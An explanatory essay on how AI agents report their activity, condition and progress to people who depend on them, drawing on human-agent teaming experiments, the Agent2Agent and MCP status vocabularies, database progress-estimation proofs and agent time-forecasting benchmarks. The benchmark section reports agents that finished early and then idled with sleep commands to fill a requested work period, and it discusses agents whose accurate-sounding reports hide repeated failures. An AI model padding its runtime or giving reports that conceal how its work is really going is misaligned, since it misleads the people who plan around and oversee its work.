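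An agent's good record may even make its remaining failures more damaging. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, cites a warning from work on adaptive autonomous teammates that people may become less able to detect and respond to failures as autonomy increases. Suppose the agent is late on only one job in a hundred, but the office has come to rely on it so heavily that an unexpected delay wastes 200 hours. If a three-hour fallback is still available at noon, a true report saves an average of 0.01 × (200 − 3) = 1.97 hours per job, which is more than it saved with the agent that was late one time in five.

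A fixed deadline helps teammates coordinate, but it only sets when the work should be finished, so they still need to know how the work is going. The colleague and the agent both know that the database is due at 17:00, and each can plan around that time. Organisations use fixed deadlines to avoid surprises. Feltovich and colleagues give the example of a closing date for research proposals, which lets the reviewers plan their own work, and note that there are often set procedures for extensions. However, the calculation above assumed a fixed deadline, and the colleague still lost two hours on average when she heard nothing before it.

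Many deadlines involve tasks that depend on each other. Two authors may have a fixed date for submitting an article, but one of them can't write her part until the other has analysed the data. She can't work out from the submission date alone which week to keep free, so she needs to know how the analysis is going.

Some people object to calling an agent a teammate. They argue that an agent is a tool, and that nobody owes a tool a place on the team or expects it to report its progress. Even Feltovich and colleagues had a lively debate among themselves about the word "team", which they describe as a rough way to characterise an ideal.

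The argument doesn't depend on calling the agent a teammate, though. It requires only that the colleague's work depend on the agent's, that things go wrong, and that she can't see what is happening. All three were true of the autopilot that hid an airliner's fuel imbalance, and an autopilot is clearly a tool. If the agent is also a tool, the duty to inform falls on the people who design and deploy it rather than on the agent. The rules for the seven robots would work just as well, since KAoS enforces them whether or not a robot understands what a team is. The objection is still a useful warning, because someone who thinks of an agent as a teammate may assume it will mention trouble unprompted, as a considerate person would, even if nobody has given it a rule to do so.

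One objection to the third premise comes from studies of human teams, which show that experienced teams often coordinate with few messages because each member anticipates what the others need. In *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, a dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Schneider (2020) starts from the benefits of this implicit coordination and asks how teams with AI agents could gain them too.

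In implicit coordination, team members rely on what they already know instead of sending messages. People who have worked together for years know each other's roles and habits, and how long each usually takes. Feltovich and colleagues note that a team facing a hard deadline will judge the situation differently if the missing work is due from a partner who always delivers. A person working with an agent has no such history with it, so she needs messages to make up for it.

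Schneider studies the other half of the problem, the agent's knowledge of the person. He focuses on how an operator wants the work done rather than what it should achieve, and represents these preferences as a ranking of quality goals. In a study with operators of simulated remotely piloted aircraft, an algorithm could estimate these rankings with what he calls heuristically acceptable accuracy. An agent with this ability might send fewer messages because it could better identify which ones matter to the operator, but it would still have to send those.

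### What experiments have found

If the argument is right, teams should do better when their members know more about each other's work. Several researchers have tested this in Blocks World for Teams, a computer game in which players search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. The players can't see each other and can see blocks only in the room they are in. Sharing information helps them avoid wasting time by searching the same room or fetching the same colour.

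Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, paired each of 16 people with a software agent for two games of six blocks. In both games the agent reported what it saw and did, with messages such as "I'm going to Room C1". In one game it also explained its goal, such as looking for an orange block. The teams took an average of 596 seconds when the agent gave its goals and 593 seconds when it didn't, a negligible difference.

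The players did notice the goals. When the agent included them, players agreed more strongly that they had a good idea of what it was doing (6.1 on a seven-point scale, up from 5.1). Ten of the 16 thought the agent gave too little information when it left its goals out, compared with one when it included them. Harbers and colleagues suggest that the game may have been too simple for the goals to matter, since players could usually guess them from the agent's actions. The agent was also fairly observable even without the goals, because it sent status messages in both games, so the experiment can't show whether those messages help.

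A later version of the game made the players more dependent on each other. Blue blocks were too heavy for one player to carry out of a room, so a second had to hold the door. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022) cites this experiment for its finding that sharing goals worked better than sharing both goals and knowledge of the world. The 12 participants finished in 4.36 minutes on average when they received only the information that bore on their own goals, 4.92 minutes when they received everything the agents knew, and 4.72 minutes when they heard only about completed deliveries. Only the difference between the first two was statistically significant. The result partly fits the argument, because the most useful messages were those that changed what the person should do. But the experiment did not establish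 that reporting more than completed deliveries helped.

Software agents have no trouble reading long messages, so teams made up entirely of them show more clearly which information is useful. Singh, Sonenberg and Miller ran such teams in the same game in *Communication and Shared Mental Models for Teams*. When tasks were highly interdependent, agents had to fit in with what their teammates were about to do, and communicating intentions contributed most to performance. When tasks were less interdependent, it helped more to communicate knowledge of the world, such as where the blocks were.

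Verhagen and colleagues tested interdependence and communication together, with 72 participants in a simulated rescue. Each person worked with a robot to find eight victims and bring them to safety in a set order within ten minutes. In one version of the task, the person and the robot each had four victims and a separate drop-off point, so they hardly needed each other. In the other, they shared all eight victims, and the robot had to ask for help because it couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls. Each person played both versions with the same one of four kinds of robot. The first, a silent robot, spoke only when it needed help. The second also reported its actions and findings, and the third added reasons, including its goals. The fourth gave each type of reason only once and sent fewer messages in the last five minutes.

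The researchers paused each game twice and asked eight questions about the robot, such as where it was and what it would do next. When the person and robot hardly depended on each other, people with the silent robot answered 18% of the questions correctly, and the other three groups answered 42% to 47%. When they depended on each other heavily, the silent group scored 56%, and only the group whose robot always gave reasons did significantly better, at 71%. Two of the eight questions in that version were about what the robot couldn't do, which people could infer from its requests for help, so the silent group's higher score doesn't necessarily mean that interdependence made people more attentive.

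Knowing more about the robot did not clearly lead to better rescues. The teams with silent robots ranked lowest on performance in both versions, but Verhagen and colleagues report a significant effect on performance only for interdependence, not for the robot's communication style. With 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also found no evidence that robots that communicated more increased people's workload in this task.

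The comparison across all the teams fits the argument best, because knowledge of the robot's state was more strongly associated with performance when the person and the robot depended on each other more. Each extra percentage point on the questions about the robot went with 0.10 more points on the performance score when they hardly depended on each other, and 0.27 more when they depended on each other heavily. This correlation may partly run the other way, since people who were coping well with the rescue would have had more time to watch what the robot was doing.

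## What the agent is doing: activity, stage and condition

At 14:10 the colleague asks the agent what it is doing. The agent has just opened the March spreadsheet, found dates in a format the database doesn't accept, and started rewriting them in the file. It could truthfully answer that it is reading a file, repairing a date format, converting the seventeenth spreadsheet or preparing the switch-over. Some of these answers would help her more than others in deciding whether to call in her testers.

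### One action, many descriptions

People usually settle on a suitable description of an activity without effort. Feltovich et al. imagine asking a professor in mid-lecture what he is doing. He will probably say that he is giving his lecture. He is also breathing and standing, but he won't mention either unless the lecture has gone on so long that his feet hurt. The researchers conclude that an activity depends on how the people involved construe it in context, and so isn't objective. Observers of familiar scenes still mostly agree about what is going on and when one activity gives way to another. The colleague can't count on that agreement, because she has never watched anyone move spreadsheets into a database.

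In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man pumping water he knows is poisoned into the tank that supplies a house. He is moving his arm up and down, operating the pump, refilling the tank and poisoning the people in the house, and Anscombe argues that these are four descriptions of a single action. The pump also clicks out a rhythm. If someone asks why he is beating out that rhythm and he replies that he wasn't aware of it, his action isn't intentional under that description, though it is under the other four.

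If the man says he is refilling the tank, he tells the truth but leaves out what the household most needs to know. Similarly, an agent that reports "checking totals" while the same comparison fails for the tenth time is accurate but leaves out the repeated failure, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

As with the clicking pump, an agent can also be doing something that its own records don't describe. Suppose the colleague corrected a date in the March file at 14:05, and the agent's rewriting has just undone her correction. Nothing in the agent's plan or notes describes this, so it can't mention it when she asks. (For software, "intentional" need only mean that a description matches a goal or step in the agent's own records.) She could find out only by comparing the file before and after, or from a program that does so.

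A true description can also be too broad or too narrow. "Preparing the switch-over" is true from the start of the job until the switch, and it would be true even if the switch never happened. "Reading a file" may be out of date before she sees it. The agent should choose the description that her next decision depends on, which is roughly the broadest one that would have to change if she ought to act differently. At 14:10 that is "still converting, no totals checked yet", because she can't start testing until the agent has checked them. But an accountant about to edit the March file needs to know that the agent is rewriting it, and a programmer whose software reads the same file needs to know about the new date format.

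This rule requires the agent to know what each person is deciding, and often it won't. Bansal and colleagues treat choosing a suitable level of detail as a challenge for all communication between people and agents, partly because different users need different amounts. A practical compromise is to divide the report into fixed parts, so that each reader can go straight to the part she needs.

### The parts of an answer

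| Part | What the agent might report at 14:10 | A decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Goal as understood | Move all forty files into the database and switch the team over by 15:00 | Whether to correct the agent's instructions |
| Current activity | Rewriting the dates in the March file | Whether the accountant can edit that file now |
| Stage | Converting; checking has not begun | Whether to call in the testers |
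| Condition | Working; needs nothing from anyone | Whether to step in |
| Next step | Convert the other files, then compare the totals | Whether to ask for a different order |
| Changes already made | New date format in nine files; the team's programs still use the spreadsheets | Whether other people must adjust their own work |

The same activity can belong to different stages of a task. An agent reading spreadsheets at 13:05 is probably finding out what the folder contains, while one reading them at 14:40 may be checking its results. An agent can also return to an earlier stage. If the totals don't match, it has to go back to converting, and the colleague would want to know that even though the agent has been busy throughout.

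The agent should report the goal in its own words, because a mistake about the goal may not show up anywhere else. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to fix a bug but may not realise that the repaired program must still work with older versions. Its activity, stage and condition would all look normal while it built the wrong repair. The researchers argue that users need a way to verify that the agent has understood what they want, as well as a way to state it.

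Bansal and colleagues also have separate entries for what the agent is about to do and for side effects or changes to the environment. Most next steps don't matter to anyone else, but the switch-over does, because anyone typing figures into a spreadsheet at that moment may lose them. A warning at 14:40 gives people time to finish or object, whereas an accurate report at 14:50 that the agent is switching the team over comes too late.

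The record of changes has to outlast the rest of the report. If the agent crashes at 14:20, its activity and next step no longer matter, but nine files still have a new date format. Whoever takes over the job, or opens one of those files next week, needs to know that. The record should list everything that has happened to the files, including any changes the agent did not intend to make.

### Waiting, blocked and struggling

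Condition is the hardest part to judge from outside, because a file count that has stopped rising looks the same whether the agent is waiting, blocked or struggling. The colleague's best response depends on whether the agent can act and whether anything already under way will help.

An agent is waiting if it can't take its next step yet, but something already under way should let it continue. For instance, if the database server is restarting, the colleague can leave the agent alone and ask only when the restart should finish.

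An agent is blocked if it can't take its next step and nothing under way will change that. For example, it may need a password that nobody has given it. Somebody has to act before it can continue. Agents can often predict a block. Feltovich and colleagues suggest that an agent could check the enabling conditions of its future actions, such as whether it has a hammer before it needs to drive a nail. If the agent checks at 13:00 whether it has the password for the switch-over, it can ask for the password nearly two hours before it needs it.

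A struggling agent keeps acting without bringing the task closer to completion. For example, it may have rewritten the conversion script four times, with every version failing on the March file. It may succeed on the fifth attempt, so the colleague has to decide how long to let it continue and whether she knows something that would help. With a blocked agent, she only has to find out what is missing. If the struggling agent gives up, it has failed, and she has to make other arrangements.

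Whether an agent is waiting or blocked can depend on what other people know. Suppose an agent asks for a password in an office chat channel. It is waiting if a colleague has read the message and is looking for the password, but blocked if nobody has read it. The agent may record "waiting for password" in both cases, so it should report what it needs, from whom, since when, and whether that person has replied.

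Feltovich and colleagues wanted robots to report both delay and struggling, which are different conditions. An agent that works steadily through unexpectedly large files is delayed but not struggling, and one that is waiting for a restart it had allowed for isn't delayed. Judging whether an agent is delayed requires an expected time for comparison. The researchers point out that people who repeat an activity develop norms for how long its parts take, and so notice when one takes unusually long. On a new kind of job, neither the agent nor its colleague may have such a norm.

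### Two standard vocabularies

Two protocols already define standard status values for agents' work. Agent2Agent, which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent hand a task to another, which may belong to a different company. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic announced in 2024, lets an agent use tools and data on a server. In both protocols, the program that requests the work is called the client, and the other side sends it status values that show how the work is going.

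Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists nine task states for version 1 of Agent2Agent. The table below omits their shared prefix, `TASK_STATE_`. Its last column gives the nearest of the five statuses in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an extension for long-running tool calls.

| Agent2Agent | Meaning | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | The agent has acknowledged the task | none |
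| `WORKING` | The agent is actively processing the task | `working` |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | The agent needs more input from the user | `input_required` |
| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | The agent can't proceed without authentication | none |
| `COMPLETED` | The task has finished successfully | `completed` |
| `FAILED` | The task has finished with an error | `failed` |
| `CANCELED` | A cancellation ended the task early | `cancelled` |
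| `REJECTED` | The agent has decided not to perform the task | none |
| `UNSPECIFIED` | The state is unknown | none |

*A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), groups these states by what they mean for the client. `SUBMITTED` and `WORKING` are active, the two `REQUIRED` states are interrupted, and `COMPLETED`, `FAILED`, `CANCELED` and `REJECTED` are terminal. `UNSPECIFIED` exists only because the data format needs a zero value. This level of detail suits a client program, because the three groups correspond closely to its choice between waiting, supplying something, and stopping to deal with the outcome.

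Some of the finer distinctions are also useful to people. Separating `AUTH_REQUIRED` from `INPUT_REQUIRED` helps because the person who can supply a password may not be the one who can answer a question about the accounts. The difference between `REJECTED` and `FAILED` matters because an agent that failed with a temporary error might succeed on a second attempt, while one that refused the task will probably refuse again. An agent may reject a task at the start, or later if it determines that it can't or won't proceed.

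However, nearly all of the colleague's questions at 14:10 are about differences within the `WORKING` state. The agent is in that state whether it is converting the first file or checking the last total, and there is no separate value for struggling. Both interrupted states are for things the client side can provide, so an agent waiting for a server to restart would also have to report `WORKING`.

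Agent2Agent's task states are coarse partly by design. Ghumare explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, meaning the client doesn't see its tools, memory or internal plan. This suits companies that don't want to show each other how their agents work. It also lets any agent use the same few states, however it divides up its task. A standard list of stages would have to fit tasks as different as converting spreadsheets, booking flights and investigating a fall in sales.

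An Agent2Agent status can include a message and a timestamp as well as the state. The agent could use the message to say that it is still converting files and has checked no totals. A person can read that easily, but a program meant to alert her when checking begins would have to interpret free text, which another agent might phrase differently. The timestamp shows when the agent recorded the status. If she looks at 14:10 and sees `WORKING` with a time of 13:02, she can tell the status is old, but not whether the agent has been converting files or stuck since then.

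The Model Context Protocol has a shorter list of values, and it gives `completed` and `failed` different meanings. When a tool hits an error, it can return a result with the `isError` flag set to true. The task is then `completed`, because the server returned a result. The server may use `failed` only for errors in JSON-RPC, the protocol's message format. For example, if the agent asks a server to change the team's database setting and the tool returns an error result saying that it couldn't, the status is `completed` even though the team's programs still use the spreadsheets.

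Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, presents this as a clearer separation between protocol errors and task errors. It probably is for programmers, because a client that reads the whole result will find the flag. A display that copies only the status word will omit the flag and could mislead its readers. An older version of the Model Context Protocol's C# software kit counted the same kind of result as `failed`, so the status word may also depend on which version a server uses.

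The Model Context Protocol also lets a client ask for progress notifications when it makes a request. According to Model Context Protocol's *Progress* (2026), the server need not send any, but each one it sends contains a number for the progress so far and may also contain a total and a message. The message should be helpful to a human reader, but the specification's example, "Reticulating splines...", is an old joke from the computer game SimCity 2000 and doesn't describe what the server is doing.

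These notifications are unsuitable for reporting trouble because the number must increase every time, even if the total is unknown. A server stuck on file 17 can't send 17 again with a message that the third attempt has failed. It can either send nothing or raise the number slightly, for example to 17.1, since the protocol allows fractions. It also can't lower the number to 11 if it finds that six of the earlier conversions were faulty.

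Tasks don't support progress notifications, so a server that turns a slow call into a task has to put progress details in an optional text field. This affects more work now that the extension is in wide use. ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？* reports that Anthropic made tasks generally available in Claude and Claude Code on 24 November 2026. A server can use a task to run an entire agent loop while Claude does other work, and the loop's status is one of the same five words.

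### Hard cases

Suppose the agent has tried to convert the March file six times and received the same error each time. Its status under both protocols is correctly "working", because it is still processing the task. The harness could detect the repetition by comparing tool calls and results, without asking the model. But repetition alone doesn't prove that the agent is struggling. An agent that checks once a minute whether a server has restarted also sends the same command and gets the same result, but it is only waiting.

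Retrying makes sense only if the agent has some reason to expect a different result. It is reasonable to retry a request to a restarting server, which will probably be available soon, but an unchanged script will fail again on an unchanged file. Feltovich and colleagues say that an agent that detects a mistake can abandon the plan, go back to the point where it went wrong, ask for help or find a new route. An agent that has made six identical attempts has done none of these. A colleague deciding whether to intervene needs to know how many attempts the agent has made, what it changed between them and when it intends to give up.

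Subagents make it harder to tell who is waiting for whom. Suppose the agent has given the last ten files to a subagent and has nothing else to do until they are ready. If the subagent is converting files, the colleague can wait. If it needs a password, she may be the only person who can help, but she won't know that if the main agent reports "working" or "waiting for subagent". The main agent should follow the chain until it reaches something that isn't waiting, and report what it finds there. In the second case, it should report that the subagent needs a password from her.

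The two protocols can pass such a request upwards. When a Model Context Protocol task is in `input_required`, the server has to list everything it needs, and the client must treat each item as if the server had asked for it directly. But the main agent may have other files to convert while it waits. It is then working on one part of the job and blocked on another, which a single status for the whole task can't show. The agent could mark the task as needing input, or keep a separate status for each part. If two subagents are each waiting for the other, both can truthfully report that they are waiting, but the job is blocked because neither will continue unless somebody intervenes.

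A misunderstood goal is harder to detect. Suppose the agent takes "every file" to mean this year's accounts, and leaves out twelve files from last year. It converts the other twenty-eight without a mistake and checks their totals. It would report `WORKING` and then `COMPLETED`, because it has succeeded at the task as it understands it. Adding "struggling" or "delayed" to the vocabulary wouldn't help, because neither would apply.

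Only the goal as the agent understands it can reveal the problem, and only if the agent states it concretely. "Converting every file" repeats the ambiguous instruction, so the colleague would have no reason to object. She would see the mistake immediately if the agent reported "Converting the 28 files from this year and leaving out the 12 from last year." This report is most useful at 13:05, before the agent has converted anything.

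The opposite problem occurs when an agent achieves its goal and keeps going. Suppose it has switched the team over by 14:30 and all the totals match, but it keeps rechecking them and renaming columns to tidy them. Its status is still `WORKING`, so the colleague waits even though the database is ready half an hour early. If she notices that it is ready and starts testing, her tests may break when the agent renames a column. She needs to know both whether the result is ready to use and whether the agent will change it again, which a single "finished" status does not distinguish.

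Agent2Agent partly separates them. It lets an agent deliver an output, which the protocol calls an artifact, before the task ends, and mark the output's final piece. The colleague's software could therefore receive the complete database while the task is still `WORKING`. But this mark shows only that the agent has delivered the whole output, so the agent would still have to promise separately not to alter the tables.

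Cancelling the task doesn't answer the second question either. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules for tasks, a server must acknowledge a cancellation request, but it doesn't have to stop the work, and the task may still end as `completed`. If the colleague cancels a task at 14:31 and starts restoring an old copy of the database as soon as she sees the acknowledgement, the server may still be writing to the database. She should wait until the task reaches a terminal status, and even then check that nothing it started is still running.

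## How far along the agent is: what progress means and whether it can be estimated

At 14:30 the agent reports that it has converted 36 of the 40 spreadsheets. It started at 13:00, so the colleague works out that each file takes two and a half minutes and the last four will take ten. She tells her testers to come at 15:00. The report is accurate, but the database won't be ready until about 19:00.

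### Thirty-six of forty

The agent took the files in alphabetical order, and the last four hold half of all the rows. If conversion time is proportional to the number of rows, the agent has done half the converting in 90 minutes and needs another 90. It then has to compare the totals, which in this version of the job takes another three hours, as long as the converting. The switch-over takes a few seconds. The whole job therefore takes six hours, and the agent has done an hour and a half of it.

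| Measure | What it means | At 14:30 | A decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps | Items finished, out of all items | 36 of 40 files, or 90% | Which files other people can start looking at |
| Share of work | Useful effort so far, out of all the effort needed | 50% of the converting, 25% of the whole job | Whether to stop the job or let it run |
| Time remaining | Clock time until the end, including any waiting | 4.5 hours | When to call in the testers |
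| Landmarks passed | Recognisable events so far, against those expected | None of the three stages finished | Whether work that depends on a stage can begin |
| Probability of finishing | The chance of finishing by a given time, or at all | Almost nil for 15:00 | Whether to prepare a fallback |

The colleague went wrong by turning a share of steps into a time. If an agent has done a share *s* of the work in time *t* and continues at the same speed, it needs *t*(1 − *s*)/*s* more. With *s* = 0.9 this gives 10 minutes, and with *s* = 0.25 it gives 270. She overestimated the share by a factor of 3.6 and therefore underestimated the remaining time by a factor of 27. Near the end of a job, even a small error in the share causes a large error in the remaining time. An agent that is 90% done and reports 99% overstates its progress by a tenth, but anyone who relies on its figure will expect it to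 finish in an eleventh of the time it needs.

Time remaining can be long even when little work is left. An agent may have one file left but be unable to open it until the only person with the password returns on Monday. The share of work left is more useful to whoever is paying for the run. *Estimating Progress of Execution for SQL Queries* gives the example of a database user who has to decide whether to terminate a long query or let it finish. Someone deciding whether to prepare a fallback needs only the probability that the agent will finish late. In the earlier calculation, preparing one was worthwhile whenever that probability was above 30%, even if the person had no idea how late the agent would be.

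People can also agree on all the figures but disagree about progress. Feltovich and colleagues point out that the winning and losing teams in a baseball game agree about how many innings are left but judge their progress towards victory differently. At 14:30, an accountant who needs only this year's accounts may have everything she wants, while the colleague has nothing she can test.

### Why the total is often unknown

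Calculating a share requires a total. In the spreadsheet job, the agent could have counted the rows in every file at 13:00 to get one, but many tasks have no total that anyone could count beforehand.

One reason is that an agent discovers part of the work while doing it. If it opens a subfolder and finds twenty more spreadsheets, the share of files it has finished might drop from 90% to 60%, although it has made no mistake and lost no work. A progress bar that can only move forwards can't show this drop.

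Mistakes also reduce the share, by turning finished work back into unfinished work. Feltovich and colleagues recommend that a machine make a new estimate whenever it recognises a mistake. In one of their examples, Joe the traveller leaves an airport restroom just before his flight closes and turns the wrong way. He notices after a few steps and can walk back at a normal pace, but if he had gone further he might have had to hurry. An agent that finds a fault in its conversion script after two files has lost a few minutes, but one that finds it after thirty-six may have to start again.

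According to Feltovich and colleagues, the effect of a change of plan on progress depends on how far the new aim differs from the old one. If the office decides at 14:30 that it wants one extra column, the agent keeps most of its work. If the office chooses a different database, the agent may be able to keep its script but little else.

Open-ended tasks have no natural end. *AgentTime* includes a set of optimisation problems in which a better solution is nearly always possible. On one of them, Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 stopped after 3.6 minutes when asked to work for ten, after 12 when asked for 40, and after 61 when asked for 150. The amount of work depended partly on the request, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the problem the model had solved after three minutes. The user can supply a total by setting a time limit or a target score. Progress is then the share of that limit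 the agent has reached, which is useful for planning but doesn't measure how good the solution is.

### Landmarks and four kinds of timing

Landmarks are useful partly because they help people judge progress without knowing the total amount of work. Feltovich and colleagues define them as recognisable things, including partial products, that should appear if the work is progressing acceptably. For example, Joe is driving from the airport to his hotel and thinks that, at the current speed of traffic, he should have reached a certain bridge by now. He hasn't, so he compares street signs with his map, finds out where he is and corrects his route, without needing to estimate how much of the journey he has completed.

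The bridge helped him because he knew when he expected to reach it. A list of the landmarks an agent has passed is likewise more informative if it includes when each was due. Suppose the agent plans to have one file converted and its totals compared by 13:20. If that hasn't happened by 13:40, the colleague learns that something is wrong more than an hour before the deadline. This landmark is also better than "ten files converted", because reaching it involves every part of the job except the switch-over and shows how long a check takes.

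Feltovich and colleagues include some less obvious landmarks, such as resource use compared with the average and the time between two events compared with the normal interval. Both require norms, and someone who has none can borrow other people's experience through maps, plans, guides and checklists. The office could also build its own norms by recording how long each job takes.

Which measure matters also depends on what sets the timing, and the researchers distinguish four cases. With a fixed deadline, the main question is whether the work will be finished by then, so a probability is enough. In the second case, the timing depends on another party's progress. The co-author waiting for her colleague's data analysis needs to know the time remaining, or at least when the analysis passes a landmark.

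In the third case, an outside event changes the timing. When a pilot is turned away from the planned landing site, the earlier estimate of the arrival time no longer applies. The pilot has to find another site by comparing the fuel each new route needs with the fuel left.

In the fourth case, the result loses its value over time. A photograph of a battlefield goes out of date faster than a weather report, which goes out of date faster than a geological survey. Part of the product is sometimes enough if it arrives in time, so the share of steps completed becomes useful again, provided the agent also reports which parts are ready. If that part won't arrive in time, the people waiting can give the work more resources or look for another source. In the spreadsheet job, the colleague might ask the agent at 14:30 to check the other thirty-six files before the four large ones. That would take 90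 minutes, and her testers could start on half of the data at 16:00.

### What database researchers proved

Database researchers began studying how to estimate progress two decades ago, in a setting precise enough for proofs. A database answers a query, or request for data, by running a plan made of operations that pass rows to one another. Each request for the next row counts as one unit of work. Progress is the number of units completed so far divided by the total, which depends on how many rows each operation will produce.

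Chaudhuri, Kaushik and Ramamurthy (2005), in *When Can We Trust Progress Estimators for SQL Queries?*, showed that an estimator can have no information about this total until late in the query. Suppose a query reads a table of 1,000 rows one at a time. Whenever a row contains the value *x* or *y*, the query looks for matching rows in a second table of 10,000 rows. The first 900 rows produce no matches. The next row contains either *x*, which matches nothing, or *y*, which matches 9,009 rows.

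| Value in the next row | Total units of work | Progress after 900 rows |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1,001 | 90% |
| *y* | 10,010 | 9% |

The database's summary statistics for each table are too coarse to show the value in a single row. After the first 900 rows, an estimator therefore has the same information in both cases and must produce the same estimate. An estimate of 90% could be wrong by a factor of ten. An estimate of 28% is wrong in both cases, but by a factor of at most about 3.2.

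The construction works for any two percentages. For example, 60% looks the same as 40% if the critical row is 60% of the way through the first table and would match either no rows or half as many rows as that table contains. If it matches none, progress is 60%. If it matches, the total work rises by half, and progress is 0.6/1.5 = 40%. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that in the worst case no estimator can guarantee anything better than "between 0% and 100%". The colleague had a similar difficulty when she could see only a count of finished files.

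The worst case isn't the usual case, though. The simplest estimator reports the share of input rows that the query has read. It works well if each row causes about the same amount of work, or if the rows arrive in an order unrelated to how much work they cause. The colleague's estimate of ten minutes failed because her files met neither condition. A second estimator suits queries that do little work per input row on average. It never reports less progress than the query has made, and its error is small. A third minimises the error in the worst case. Favourable conditions were fairly common in tests on benchmark and real data, but no method can reliably detect from the running query whether they hold, so a database can't always pick the right estimator.

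The theorem is about database queries, but the reasoning behind it also applies to agents. No estimator can distinguish two jobs that have looked identical so far, and an agent's unopened files can hide as much work as the unread rows of a table. Progress is in one respect harder to estimate for agents, because an agent may change its plan halfway through, while a query follows a fixed one.

Agents also have an advantage in that they can look ahead, whereas the theorem's estimator can use only the rows that the query has already returned. Counting the rows in all forty files would have taken the agent a few seconds and shown at 13:00 that four of them held half the data. An agent can also choose the order of its work. If it converts the files in random order, the time per file so far is a fair sample of the time per file to come. If it starts with the largest, it meets the most time-consuming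 surprises early. Looking ahead won't reveal everything, though, since a row count doesn't show which file has dates in a format that will take an hour to repair.

### What agents know about time

The simplest way to get an estimate is to ask the agent. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a text, and then timed them. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models underestimated, with medians of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration, and their estimates had no significant correlation with how long the tasks took.

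Garikaparthi argues that the models make these errors because their training data includes a lot about how long tasks take people, but nothing in their prompts indicates how fast they are running. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one graphics processor, 20 on a cheaper one and 8 over a network. The models may also have relied on how difficult a task sounded. In eleven pairs of tasks, the task labelled harder was quicker, and GPT-5 correctly identified the slower task in only two. GPT-4o got about half right, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

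Estimates made after the work was done were also wrong. GPT-4o estimated that responses which had taken 8 seconds had taken 42. In six longer tasks with tools, it estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes. Garikaparthi argues that the limitation is architectural and that adding external timestamps won't be enough to solve it.

Later results suggest that timestamps solve a good part of the problem. *AgentTime* tested newer models in the harnesses people actually use, with Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. One experiment took completed runs of 23 tasks and asked the agents how long each had taken. With an elapsed-time tool, the agents were almost exactly right. With only the ordinary session record, they were still close, because they could find clock readings in logs and tool results. Without these cues, Sol's typical error grew from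 a factor of 1.07 to 5.4, and the other two models' errors reached a factor of about 2.6. The agents were evidently reading the time from the record instead of sensing it. Much of the increase in error came from quiz questions that took very little time. When those were excluded, the errors were factors of 1.4 to 2.0.

Forecasting is harder because work that hasn't been done yet has left no record. The researchers asked each agent to estimate how many minutes it would need for each of 222 tasks, and compared the estimates with the times taken in separate runs that had no time limit.

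| Agent | Median forecast | Median runtime | Forecasts that were too long | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8 times |

The typical error is an average of the factors by which the forecasts were too long or too short. If Fable forecasts an hour, an error of that size means the task takes either 23 minutes or 2 hours 36 minutes. The colleague could plan very little around such a forecast.

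Some of this error is easy to correct. Sol's forecasts were about three times too long on average, whether the task was short or long, so dividing them by three would help. Fable's were only 1.3 times too long on average, and most of its error is scatter, which no fixed correction can remove.

The longer tasks did at least get longer forecasts, which was not true in the preliminary experiments with earlier models. In those experiments, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast roughly an hour and a half for nearly every program they had to rebuild. Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, but its forecasts gave almost no information about which runs would be long. The newer models may be better at this, or the newer test may be easier. The newer test ranges from quiz questions to research projects, and an agent needs little self-knowledge to forecast that a research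 project will take longer. A colleague who wants to know which of two similar folders of spreadsheets will take longer needs a forecast more like those in the earlier test.

In the preliminary experiments, extra information didn't reliably improve the forecasts either. Giving the agents the documentation, or letting them explore the program first, left the errors much the same, and Sol simply forecast longer times. An agent that looks ahead and sees a count of rows may therefore not use it well, though the count should help if somebody puts it into a calculation.

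### Working until the clock runs out

If forecasts are unreliable, the user could instead tell the agent how long to work, such as an hour. *AgentTime* tested this by adding an instruction to work for the full length of a given period. It usually tried three periods per task, the longest sixteen times the shortest. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, working only 1.9 times longer when the requested time was sixteen times longer.

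Some of Astra's punctual runs ended with a long wait. Among the 158 runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, 14 included an explicit sleep command, which makes the computer pause for a set time, after the agent appeared to have finished. An agent that finished after 20 minutes of a requested hour could pause for 40 minutes and return on time. In another 74 runs, the agent spent the last part re-checking its earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. Sleeping is one way to fill the hour the instruction asked for, and the researchers note that it isn't in itself evidence that an agent is trying to evade monitoring.

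For an observer, such a run reverses the spreadsheet example. Forty minutes into the hour, the agent has used 67% of its time, but it may have already finished all its work, leaving a colleague who needs the result waiting unnecessarily. The extra time raised the score for only about a quarter of the tasks. For nearly two thirds, each agent got the same score with its longest request as with its shortest. An instruction to return as soon as the result is ready, and no later than 15:00, would serve her better than one to work until 15:00.

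### Estimating what remains, and warning early

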